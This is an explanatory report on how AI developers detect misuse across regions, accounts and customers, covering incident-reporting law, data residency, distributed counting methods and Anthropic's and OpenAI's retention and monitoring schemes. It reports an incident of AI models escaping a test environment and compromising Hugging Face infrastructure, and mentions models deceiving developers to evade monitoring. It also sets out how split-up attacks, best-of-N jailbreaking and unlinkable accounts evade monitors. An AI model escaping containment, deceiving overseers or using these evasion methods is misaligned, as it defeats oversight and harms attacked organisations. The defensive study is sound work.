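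The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary EU code for general-purpose AI, sets deadlines for that duty. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It then updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines for first reports run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors poorly may learn of an incident late and still report it on time.

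The Code does not require a developer to store every prompt. It lists privacy-preserving logging as one of eleven examples of how to monitor a model after release. The first report of an incident covers dates, harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, and the developer can provide the inputs and outputs behind the incident later. If the developer does not yet have some of this information, it records what is missing. But it has to keep whatever it gathers about the incident for five years, so staff must copy relevant text out of a 30-day log before that text expires.

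The omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, order some companies to retain data needed to check compliance. It can usually do so when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office's inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, but the Office can demand information from the company and fine it for each day it fails to comply with a formal decision. Companies that make high-risk systems in this group will report incidents to the Office, which will pass the information to the relevant national authority.

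Early incident reporting under the EU AI Act has been uneven. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) found that the company had sent no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so the missing report does not prove a violation. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal information requests on 24 August,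 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold for reporting. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Other reportable events include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Like the EU code, SB 53 does not require developers to keep customers' prompts.

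A European government that wanted AI companies to keep metadata on everyone might face a constitutional limit. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion on a Belgian law that requires telecoms companies to keep metadata. He would allow blanket retention only under strict conditions, including a "genuinely watertight separation" of the categories of data so that nobody can combine them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). His opinion is about telecoms and does not bind the court. If the same reasoning were applied to AI, a government could require companies to keep the records, but the companies could not combine them to find abuse.

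### US orders reach logs stored abroad

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether a US warrant could cover emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires communications and remote-computing providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. An AI developer that processes customers' data over the internet probably counts as such a provider, though courts have rarely had to decide this. If its staff in California can retrieve a log from Frankfurt, storing the log in Germany does not protect it from a valid US order.

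Investigators still need the right legal process, generally a warrant for the text of prompts and a subpoena or court order for account records. The provider can also object that disclosure would break foreign law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify a transfer, so a company may have to break one law to obey the other. Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that the US would never obtain French data without French approval, though he said it had not happened. Some customers therefore use sovereign clouds, in which a local company controls both the machines and the storage.

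An order for stored records yields nothing if the provider never kept them, but a court can order a provider to stop deleting records. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs as evidence in the New York Times's copyright suit. The requirement lasted until September and did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

The EU has since adopted a similar principle. Since August 2026, its e-evidence rules have let prosecutors in one member state order many online service providers to produce data regardless of where they store it.

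### Requirements that come from contracts

Many customers ask for more than the law requires. The GDPR does not require a company to store its data in the EU, and Japan's privacy law does not generally require storage in Japan. OpenAI makes the removal of content logs a condition of using its Japanese region, which is a product decision. EU financial rules in force since January 2025 require an insurer's contract with its technology supplier to name the countries where the supplier will process and store data, but the insurer can accept a country outside the EU.

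A customer may insist on European storage anyway, because it wants to avoid assessing US law or fears the transatlantic framework will not last. The developer can negotiate over this demand or refuse to sell its strongest models without a log, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It has neither option with the UAE's health-data law.

### An attack served from Frankfurt

Suppose a US developer runs its own model in Frankfurt through a German subsidiary and has signed the EU code. A software company in Singapore resells access to the model through a single account. The developer's classifiers flag requests from this account that look like steps in a break-in at a German electricity company.

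The GDPR applies to the records even though the users live in Singapore, because the developer processes them through its European subsidiary. The developer can still combine the records in the United States if it has joined the Data Privacy Framework or uses standard contractual clauses, though its contract may be more restrictive.

| Record | What the law allows | What a strict residency contract may change | Who may read it |
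|---|---|---|---|
| Account, times and token counts | Pooling in the US | Usually nothing | The developer's abuse team |
| Classifier results | Pooling in the US | Seldom specified | The developer's abuse team |
| Flagged prompts and responses | Pooling what the investigation needs | The text stays in Europe, or nobody keeps it | Authorised staff, perhaps only in Europe |
| The reseller's list of its users | Sharing for an investigation, with comparable protection abroad | The reseller may limit what it shares | The reseller, and the developer if it receives a copy |

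Singapore's privacy law requires the reseller to ensure comparable protection for personal data that it sends abroad. This requirement does not prevent the developer from monitoring its own service. The reseller's list of users matters because the developer sees only one account, and the attacker may be one of thousands of people using it.

If the break-in succeeds and is serious, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts the power supply. If the attack fails, the developer may not have to report it at all. Under EU cybersecurity law, the electricity company must also send the German authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The developer would have to make a similar report if the attack seriously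 disrupted its own service. As a cloud provider, it would normally report to the country of its main EU establishment, which might be Ireland rather than Germany.

California would require a report only if the incident met SB 53's definition, and a break-in directed by a person probably would not. The developer would normally have nothing to report in Singapore. But if the attacker had got in by stealing the reseller's customer data, the reseller might have to notify Singapore's privacy regulator within three days of concluding that the breach was notifiable.

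US investigators could obtain the Frankfurt records from the developer with the appropriate order, and German prosecutors could use their own powers to get them. If the account had ZDR, neither would find the prompts in those records. The developer could still send the AI Office its first report on time, but it would depend on whatever the reseller had kept to explain later what the model had been asked to do.

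## Detecting abuse spread over requests, accounts and regions

In a case like the attack served from Frankfurt, the law usually lets the developer pool the records it needs. Detecting the attack from those records depends on the kind of check used. A real-time classifier examines one request at a time, so it can run alongside the model in any region. Cross-request detection compares several requests, sessions or accounts, so it needs records from every place that served them.

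### Checks on a single request

Real-time classifiers need no stored text, and as of November 2026 Anthropic applied them to all traffic, including that of ZDR customers, according to its *Covered Models*. Adding a region does not weaken this check if the new site runs the same classifier with the same settings.

Keeping the settings equal takes some work. Suppose a provider has 20 sites. At 19 of them the classifier lets through 1% of harmful requests, but the last site still runs an old version that lets through 50%. If the provider routes requests to sites at random, the share that gets through is

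0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%

One outdated site in twenty has more than tripled the failures. The result is worse if customers can choose their region, because an abuser who finds the outdated site can keep using it.

Unequal thresholds also make later comparisons unreliable. If Frankfurt flags every score above 0.7 and Virginia only scores above 0.9, an account with 40 flags in Frankfurt and 10 in Virginia may have behaved the same way in both places. A provider can correct for this if it records the score and classifier version with each result, not just the flag.

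A classifier trained mostly on English tends to score other languages less reliably, so a single threshold catches a different share of the harm in each language. The provider therefore has to set thresholds by the language of the text. Every site needs all of these thresholds, because under global routing a Polish prompt may run in Oregon. Human review is harder to spread across regions. If a provider lets only staff in one region open that region's text, it needs people there who can read every language its customers use.

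### Campaigns that single checks miss

The Next Web reported OpenAI's example of a cyberattack that looks like ordinary research. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Since one person held both conversations, the provider could connect them by account. OpenAI also wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, which is harder.

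The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. Their software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. According to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), the agent did roughly 80–90% of the intrusion.

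*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes another attacker, working alone, who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI each log calls by account on their own services, so neither company's logs would have covered the whole operation, even if each had pooled logs from all its regions.

Fraud can be spread out in the same way. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) discusses people who used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. A cover letter or an interview answer reveals little by itself, so the provider had to compare many users.

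A change of region can be a sign that an access key has been stolen. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported that some misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. Suppose an insurer normally sends its requests through Frankfurt, and a thief starts using its key through Virginia. In Virginia's records alone, the thief looks like an ordinary new customer. To notice the change, the provider has to compare where requests entered the service, because under global routing it can learn little about the user from where the model ran.

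These accounts cover only campaigns that someone caught, and Anthropic uses the argument to justify its 30-day retention rule. None of them gives records being in different regions as a reason for late detection. Good evidence shows that abusers spread work over sessions and accounts, but the claim that multiple regions make detection harder is an inference from how monitoring works.

### A global alarm from local counts

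The simplest way to join records is to add up counts. Suppose a developer with 20 regions wants an alarm when an account sends 1,000 flagged requests in a month. If each region has its own alarm at 1,000, the account can send 999 to each region, or 19,980 in total, without setting off any alarm.

If an account has at most 49 flagged requests in each of 20 regions, its total is at most 980. An account with 1,000 flagged requests must therefore have reached 50 in at least one region. In general, with k regions and a global alarm at T, at least one region must have reached T/k by the time the total reaches T. A local alert at 50 that triggers a global count therefore cannot miss an account that reaches 1,000, as long as the central system keeps counting after the alert, because the first count will often be far below 1,000.

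A local alert threshold of 50 flagged requests produces many false alerts. Suppose the number of accounts with at least x flagged requests in a region is proportional to 1/x. Then 20 times as many accounts reach 50 as reach 1,000, so if 500 accounts reach 1,000, about 10,000 reach 50. A global count for each account takes 20 short queries and 20 replies, so counting for all 10,000 takes 400,000 small messages, which cost a large provider almost nothing. Sending all 10,000 accounts to human reviewers would be expensive, so the local alert should only start a global count.

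The rule is less useful for rare events. If the alarm is set at 20 events and there are 20 regions, T/k is 1, so each region might as well report every event. The rule also does little to detect abuse spread over many accounts. If a group spreads 1,000 flagged requests evenly over 100 accounts and 20 regions, each account sends an average of 0.5 flagged requests to each region. Unless the provider already knows that the accounts belong together, it will count each one separately, and no local count has to rise above one.

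### Keeping a running total

Once an account has triggered a global count, the central system could ask every site for a new figure after each event, but it doesn't have to. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi (2008), in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, give a method that works in rounds. The central system takes half the remaining distance to the alarm and divides it by the number of sites:

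step = (1,000 − 0) / (2 × 20) = 25

Each time a site has counted another 25 events, it sends a short notice. After 20 notices the central system ends the round. The total is then between 500 and 956, because each of the 19 sites that didn't send the last notice may have up to 24 unreported events. The central system collects the exact counts and sets a new step. If the total is 600, there are 400 left to go and the next step is 10.

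The remaining distance to the threshold T at least halves in each round, so an alarm accurate to 5% needs at most six rounds. Six rounds take about 120 notices, plus the exact counts at the end of each round. The number of notices depends on the number of sites and the accuracy, not on T, so a threshold of a million needs about as many notices as a threshold of a thousand.

A provider may also want to know the total at all times, for example to rank accounts by flagged requests. Huang, Yi and Zhang (2011), in *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks*, start from a simple rule under which each site reports whenever its count has grown by a fixed percentage. With 5%, the central system's figure for every site is always within 5% of the truth, and so is the sum. The number of reports a site sends on the way to a million events is about

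ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05) ≈ 283

Twenty sites with a million events each would send about 5,700 messages, or one for every 3,500 events. (The true number is a little lower, because small whole numbers grow by more than 5% at a time.)

Earlier research proved that no method without randomness can do much better than this rule. Huang and colleagues improve on it by adding randomness. Sites report at random moments, and the central system adds an estimate of what it has missed. The errors of different sites partly cancel, so the number of messages grows with the square root of the number of sites rather than in proportion to it. For 20 regions, this could reduce the number of messages by a factor of about 4.5, but that number is already tiny. The reduction matters more when thousands of individual machines report their own counts.

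Both methods assume that messages arrive instantly and that every site is working. Delays do little harm. If messages take a fifth of a second to arrive, an account sending 100 flagged requests a second gets about 20 extra requests in before the alarm. A site that stops reporting is more dangerous because it looks the same as a site with nothing to report, so each site should also send a regular signal that it is still counting.

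### Sharing counts without sharing names

To add up an account's counts across sites, the provider needs every site to use the same identifier for that account. Each site can create the identifier by putting the account number through a keyed hash, a function that uses a secret key to turn the number into a code. With the same key, an account gets the same code everywhere, and someone who steals the table of counts without the key can't easily work out whose counts it holds. Under the GDPR, the codes usually remain personal data for a company that can reverse or match them, so the provider still needs a legal ground for moving them.

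Counts from several sites can't simply be added when the sites record the same thing. If the provider wants to know how many internet addresses use a key, an address that appears in both Frankfurt and Virginia should count once. *What's Different* treats this problem for computer networks, where several routers can observe the same traffic.

One standard way to count the different addresses using a key is a sketch, a small summary that sites can merge. Each site hashes every address to a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the 1,000 smallest numbers. An address gives the same number at every site, so duplicates disappear when the central system merges the lists. If the 1,000th smallest number in the merged list is 0.2, there are about 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 different addresses. Each list takes about 8 kilobytes, and the typical error is around 3%. A key that is normally used from five addresses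 and suddenly is used from 5,000 has probably leaked.

Some statistics take far more communication to track than others. Cormode and colleagues also study a measure of repetition, the sum of the squared frequencies, which rises when a few items dominate. With 20 sites and 5% error, their formulas for the communication needed give roughly 86 for a plain count, 8,000 for the number of distinct items and 720,000 for the measure of repetition. The formulas leave out constant factors and some logarithms, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

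Secure aggregation goes further and hides each site's count from the central system. Suppose a developer and two cloud companies want to know how many flagged requests a customer has sent to all three, but none wants to disclose its own figure. The true counts are 300, 450 and 290. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts:

| Participant | True count | Secret numbers | What it sends |
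|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 300 | +500 +200 | 1,000 |
| First cloud company | 450 | −500 +800 | 750 |
| Second cloud company | 290 | −800 −200 | −710 |
| Total | 1,040 | 0 | 1,040 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the total is correct even though no participant has revealed its count. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can cope if a participant drops out. A company that runs all its own sites gains little from the method, since it can usually move metadata anyway. It is more useful between companies, but they all need to use the same code for the same customer. A participant can also spoil the total unnoticed by sending a false count.

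A total of 1,040 also doesn't reveal what the customer was doing. Each kind of question needs its own kind of data:

| Question | What the sites share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Has this account passed a limit? | A number | Equal thresholds at every site |
| From how many addresses does this key arrive? | A sketch | Duplicates |
| Do these requests add up to an attack? | Text, or data derived from it | Meaning, and contracts that keep text in a region |
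| Does one group control these accounts? | Payment details, addresses, timing | Innocent users share these too |

### Monitors that remember one user

Most tests of cross-request detection look at the last two questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues began with a single user. They gave classifiers prompts from harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts, mixed with similar prompts from acceptable tasks. They then measured how well each classifier ranked the prompts from harmful tasks above the others, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on these prompts and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After training on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89 respectively.

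They then had the monitor keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of 10 to 400, and had a language model read them together. This raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because ordinary requests soon push older evidence out of a fixed window. Even so, false alarms rose considerably when harmful prompts were a small share of a user's traffic. They also assumed that the provider can trace every request to the right user.

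A memory can also hold too much. Azarafrooz, of the company Intrinsec AI, compared three ways of giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same evidence to decide whether a series of sessions contained an attack. The model read each session separately, the whole log at once, or only the 50 entries that a ranking program had scored as most informative. The first test set contained 26 attacks and 28 innocent cases, half of which resembled attacks. In a second set, another model had rewritten the suspicious sessions to look more innocent.

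| What the model read | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, rewritten | False alarms on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The whole log fitted well within the model's input limit, so truncation did not cause the poor result. On the rewritten set, reading the whole log uncovered five of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed, but it missed six that the session-by-session check had caught. The test covered only 26 attacks and one family of models, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But the results suggest that a provider could gather all its regional logs in one place and still miss many of the attacks in them, and that it should keep checking sessions individually.

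Timing is another weakness. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 conversations between users and agents. It counted a warning as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the agent completed the goal. The monitors the paper recommends reached an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks, but every monitor was poor at raising its first warning within that period. A late warning may help an investigation, but it can't recover stolen data.

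### Monitors that compare accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that works across accounts while requests are still coming in. A standard classifier first scores each conversation. The monitor then computes an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, and places the conversation in a cluster with similar ones from other users. If a conversation looks suspicious, or its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

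The monitor compares each new request with the centre of each cluster, because comparing it with every old request would be too slow. Only a small share of requests reaches the language model, and about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

In the tests, the researchers split cyberattacks over many accounts and hid them among 10 or 100 times as many innocent conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

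| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85% | 9.01% |

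The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But few providers would accept blocking 4.3% of innocent conversations, which is 43,000 in every million. Attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred in real traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew. However, the monitor used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a provider could probably do better with a current one.

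Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could land in different clusters if their wording differed enough, and that ambiguous old examples stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same prompt when they switch accounts. Brown and colleagues don't consider the problem solved, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

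All the traffic in these tests was in one stream. Suppose instead that 20 regions each keep their own clusters, and the language model reads a cluster only once it has five suspicious conversations. If a campaign produced 40 such conversations, spread evenly, each region would have two and none would reach the threshold. With a shared set of clusters, the campaign would reach eight times the threshold. The regions could share scores and cluster centres, and move text only when a cluster needs a closer look. But embeddings can reveal much of the text they were made from, so a contract that requires content to stay in a region may cover them too.

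In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect abuse without any account data. They trained a program to recognise when requests on seemingly different subjects serve the same harmful purpose. A second program checks for innocent requests that merely share a topic. In a collection of 3.62 million requests, the system found more than 76% of harmful purposes that were not in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

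In a later and much harder test, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched the attackers' requests with innocent ones that asked for the same thing. None of the ten defences they tried both stopped the attacks and stayed within strict limits on blocking innocent users. They also proved that a defence that rarely blocks innocent users can't protect against attackers who retry through accounts the provider can't link, unless the provider has some other evidence. They suggest linking identities more reliably or making new ones costly. Pooling every region's text would not solve this problem, because the same set of requests could come from one attacker or from several unrelated people.

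### False alerts in a larger crowd

Groups of ordinary users can also look coordinated. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper on groups that copy a model by collecting its answers, gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. A company's scripts may also send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. An alarm for unusually coordinated groups will therefore always flag some group.

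The paper estimates how large a hostile group must be before it stands out. If the monitor can recognise a type of use but can't tell which accounts are working together, the smallest detectable group grows with the square root of the number of ordinary accounts. With 100,000 ordinary accounts, of which 0.25% normally show that type of use, the smallest detectable group is about 14 hostile accounts over twelve weeks.

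The same formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of pooling data across regions. If the 100,000 accounts are divided equally among 20 regions that monitor separately, the limit in each region falls to 14 / √20, or about three accounts. A group spread evenly over all 20 regions could then have about 63 accounts before any region detected it, while pooled monitoring would detect it at about 14. Local monitoring is better for a group that stays in one region, because it can detect about three accounts where pooled monitoring needs 14. A provider therefore has a reason to run both. Real traffic did not fit one of the paper's other models, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

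Both kinds of monitoring produce alerts that someone has to review. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring at a very large computing company, concludes that the analysts' time limits how much the company can detect. It recommends using fixed rules to combine signals about the same identity before passing them to a language model. A language model was good at removing false alerts, but it also dismissed a third of the real attacks. If 30 of 10,000 alerts were real, a filter with that error rate would make the analysts' list much shorter but remove about ten of the attacks.

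## Monitoring data held by the customer

A monitor can compare requests over several weeks only if someone has kept them. Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no text. Anthropic, for example, can then search little more than classifier results and metadata. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer a compromise in which the customer stores the prompts and responses and the provider's software scans them for signs of abuse. This lets a bank keep its text in its own region while the monitor still has some history to examine. But it also gives the customer some control over the evidence, which is a problem if the customer is under suspicion.

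### From a 30-day rule to customer storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic started keeping all prompts to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and all their responses, for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic calls them Covered Models and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted to use the new ones. On Microsoft's cloud, this meant opening a separate subscription.

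Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes most of the text after 30 days but can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

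Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Regulated companies objected, telling Anthropic that they have to notify their customers and update contracts for every new company that stores their data. In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that the company might lose business unless its competitors adopted the same rule, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes.

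OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models, and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), its system for finding abuse across requests without letting its staff read them. A day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was softening its rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours working on an alternative with customers.

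Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic still listed this arrangement in late November, by which time it included Fable 5.2. Anthropic had argued in June that it needed stored text to detect the worst misuse, so it accepted a gap of some months in detecting such misuse among these customers. It could choose who qualified, which presumably reduced the risk.

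*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that EFS entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) described it as already in place at its first customers. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September, and by 23 November its documentation listed PSP among its data controls and referred customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper. Customers can therefore turn both systems on, but their availability doesn't show how much abuse they find.

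### Where the text goes

EFS consists of three options that Anthropic lets customers turn on separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. A company that has "adopted EFS" may therefore still have its text in Anthropic's storage, encrypted with keys that the company manages.

Suppose an insurer turns on all three and asks Fable 5.2 to summarise a claimant's letter. The model answers as usual, and the letter and summary go into the insurer's account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted under the insurer's key. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. If they find a pattern, they flag it to the insurer, whose own staff investigate.

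Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the insurer's cloud company bills it for storage, reads, writes and data transfer. Suppose the insurer uses 10 billion tokens a month, which is about 40 gigabytes of text. At the prices used earlier for Google's traffic, storing it costs 80 cents a month. If Anthropic's software rereads the whole 30-day window every day and each reading leaves the cloud region, the transfers cost much more:

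40 gigabytes × 30 readings × $0.10 = $120 a month

The insurer can easily afford this, but where the reading software runs still matters. If the store is in Frankfurt and the software runs in Virginia, copies of the letters cross the Atlantic every day. Running the software near the store would avoid the transfer and the legal questions about it. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement where the software runs.

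In OpenAI's design, ZDR customers' text also stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The main difference is that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. In August OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted under keys that the customer controls.

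PSP could restore some of the monitoring that OpenAI loses when a customer chooses a region such as Japan. OpenAI lists PSP as a form of ZDR, so it presumably meets the region's retention condition. A Japanese company could then keep its text in Japan and still have software check it across requests.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read it | Who receives a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered Models, default | Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic's software, and approved reviewers after a flag | Anthropic |
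| EFS, all options on | The customer | Anthropic's software and the customer's staff | The customer |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | OpenAI's software and the customer's staff | The customer in full, OpenAI as category and severity |
| Private Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's software, and staff only if the law requires it | Probably as for ZDR with PSP |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged items only | OpenAI's software and reviewers | OpenAI |

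### OpenAI's two fallbacks

If OpenAI does not allow a customer to use zero data retention (ZDR) with a particular model, it uses Private Retention or Safety Retention instead and stores some of the text itself.

Besides flagged items, Private Retention (formerly called Eyes Off) keeps a sample of other requests. The sample matters because an attacker who splits up a task is trying to keep every piece from being flagged. Suppose OpenAI kept a random 5% of unflagged requests (it does not give the real figure in its documentation), and an attacker split a break-in into 40 harmless-looking requests. On average the log would hold two of them. The chance that it held none is

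0.95^40 ≈ 13%

and the chance that it held five or more is only about 5%. A monitor would do better with every request from 5% of accounts, because it could then read the whole attack in one case out of twenty.

Safety Retention has no such sample, so it keeps none of the unflagged pieces of a split-up attack, but OpenAI's staff may read what it does keep. OpenAI gives companies advance notice, which an honest company needs so that it can tell its own clients. A dishonest company can also learn from the notice that OpenAI is about to start reading, and move to another provider.

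Only three of OpenAI's endpoints support the fallbacks. ZDR also covers others, such as those for image generation and real-time voice. Hospitals and other customers with OpenAI's health-data agreement may process patient records on eligible endpoints under either fallback, even though OpenAI then retains some of the text.

### Software that reads what staff cannot

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that, under both designs, the company's software has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. Promising that employees can't see the text is therefore different from promising that the company's systems can't. Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, described EFS as monitoring "done via automated systems we provide to you". That may reassure a customer who worries about employees reading its text, but not one who wants the provider to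 have no technical access.

Encryption keys held by the customer only partly solve this. OpenAI says that in a separate product, Enterprise Key Management, its systems create a data key to encrypt the text, then have the customer's key service encrypt the data key with a master key that OpenAI never receives. To read the text later, OpenAI's software sends the data key to the customer's service to be decrypted. The customer can refuse, but whenever it agrees, OpenAI's software holds the decrypted key and the readable text in memory. An administrator with enough access to the machine could in principle copy both.

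Confidential computing is a way to shut out the administrator. Used for safety review, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A processor loads the review program into a protected area of memory. The chip encrypts this memory, so the people who run the machine can't read it.
2. The chip signs a statement of which program it has loaded, which is called attestation.
3. The customer's key service compares the statement with a list of approved programs. If it matches, the service releases the key to that program alone.
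4. The program decrypts the stored conversations inside the protected memory, looks for patterns and outputs only a category and a severity.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that these techniques can support strong safety checks without routine human access. He leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, so the company is clearly interested. But neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentioned confidential computing, so the promise that staff can't read the text could rest on ordinary access rules.

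Tetali lists software updates as one of the difficulties. Any change to the review program changes the statement the chip signs, so the customer has to approve the new version before its key service will release the key. If 500 customers take between a day and a month to approve an update, the provider will still be running old monitors at many of them just after it learns of a new kind of attack. Letting the provider approve its own updates would remove the delay, but the customer would again have to trust the provider.

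Even a program that outputs only labels can leak text if someone designs it to. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, a label has 64 possible values, so it can carry 6 bits. A thousand false labels could carry 750 bytes, enough for a short letter. Customers can reduce this risk by inspecting the program and limiting how many labels it may send. The server that runs the model is a bigger risk, because it has to read each prompt to answer it. If that server is outside the protected area, someone could copy the text from it even if the stored copy is protected.

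*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in early September neither company had explained how its software reads the text, or published its criteria for calling something an attack or an independent audit of its design. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible but difficult to verify. He points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that security products have worked with derived signals for a generation.

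### Abuse that spans several customers

A customer can collect its requests from every region in its own store. For detecting abuse inside one company, this largely solves the problem of records scattered over 20 regions. But the text is then divided by customer, and the provider can't merge those stores on its own authority, as it often could with its own regional logs.

If a thief steals access keys from a bank, a retailer and a law firm, and uses each for a third of the same break-in, then under EFS each company has a third of the conversations. Each security team may receive a flag about its fragment, or no flag.

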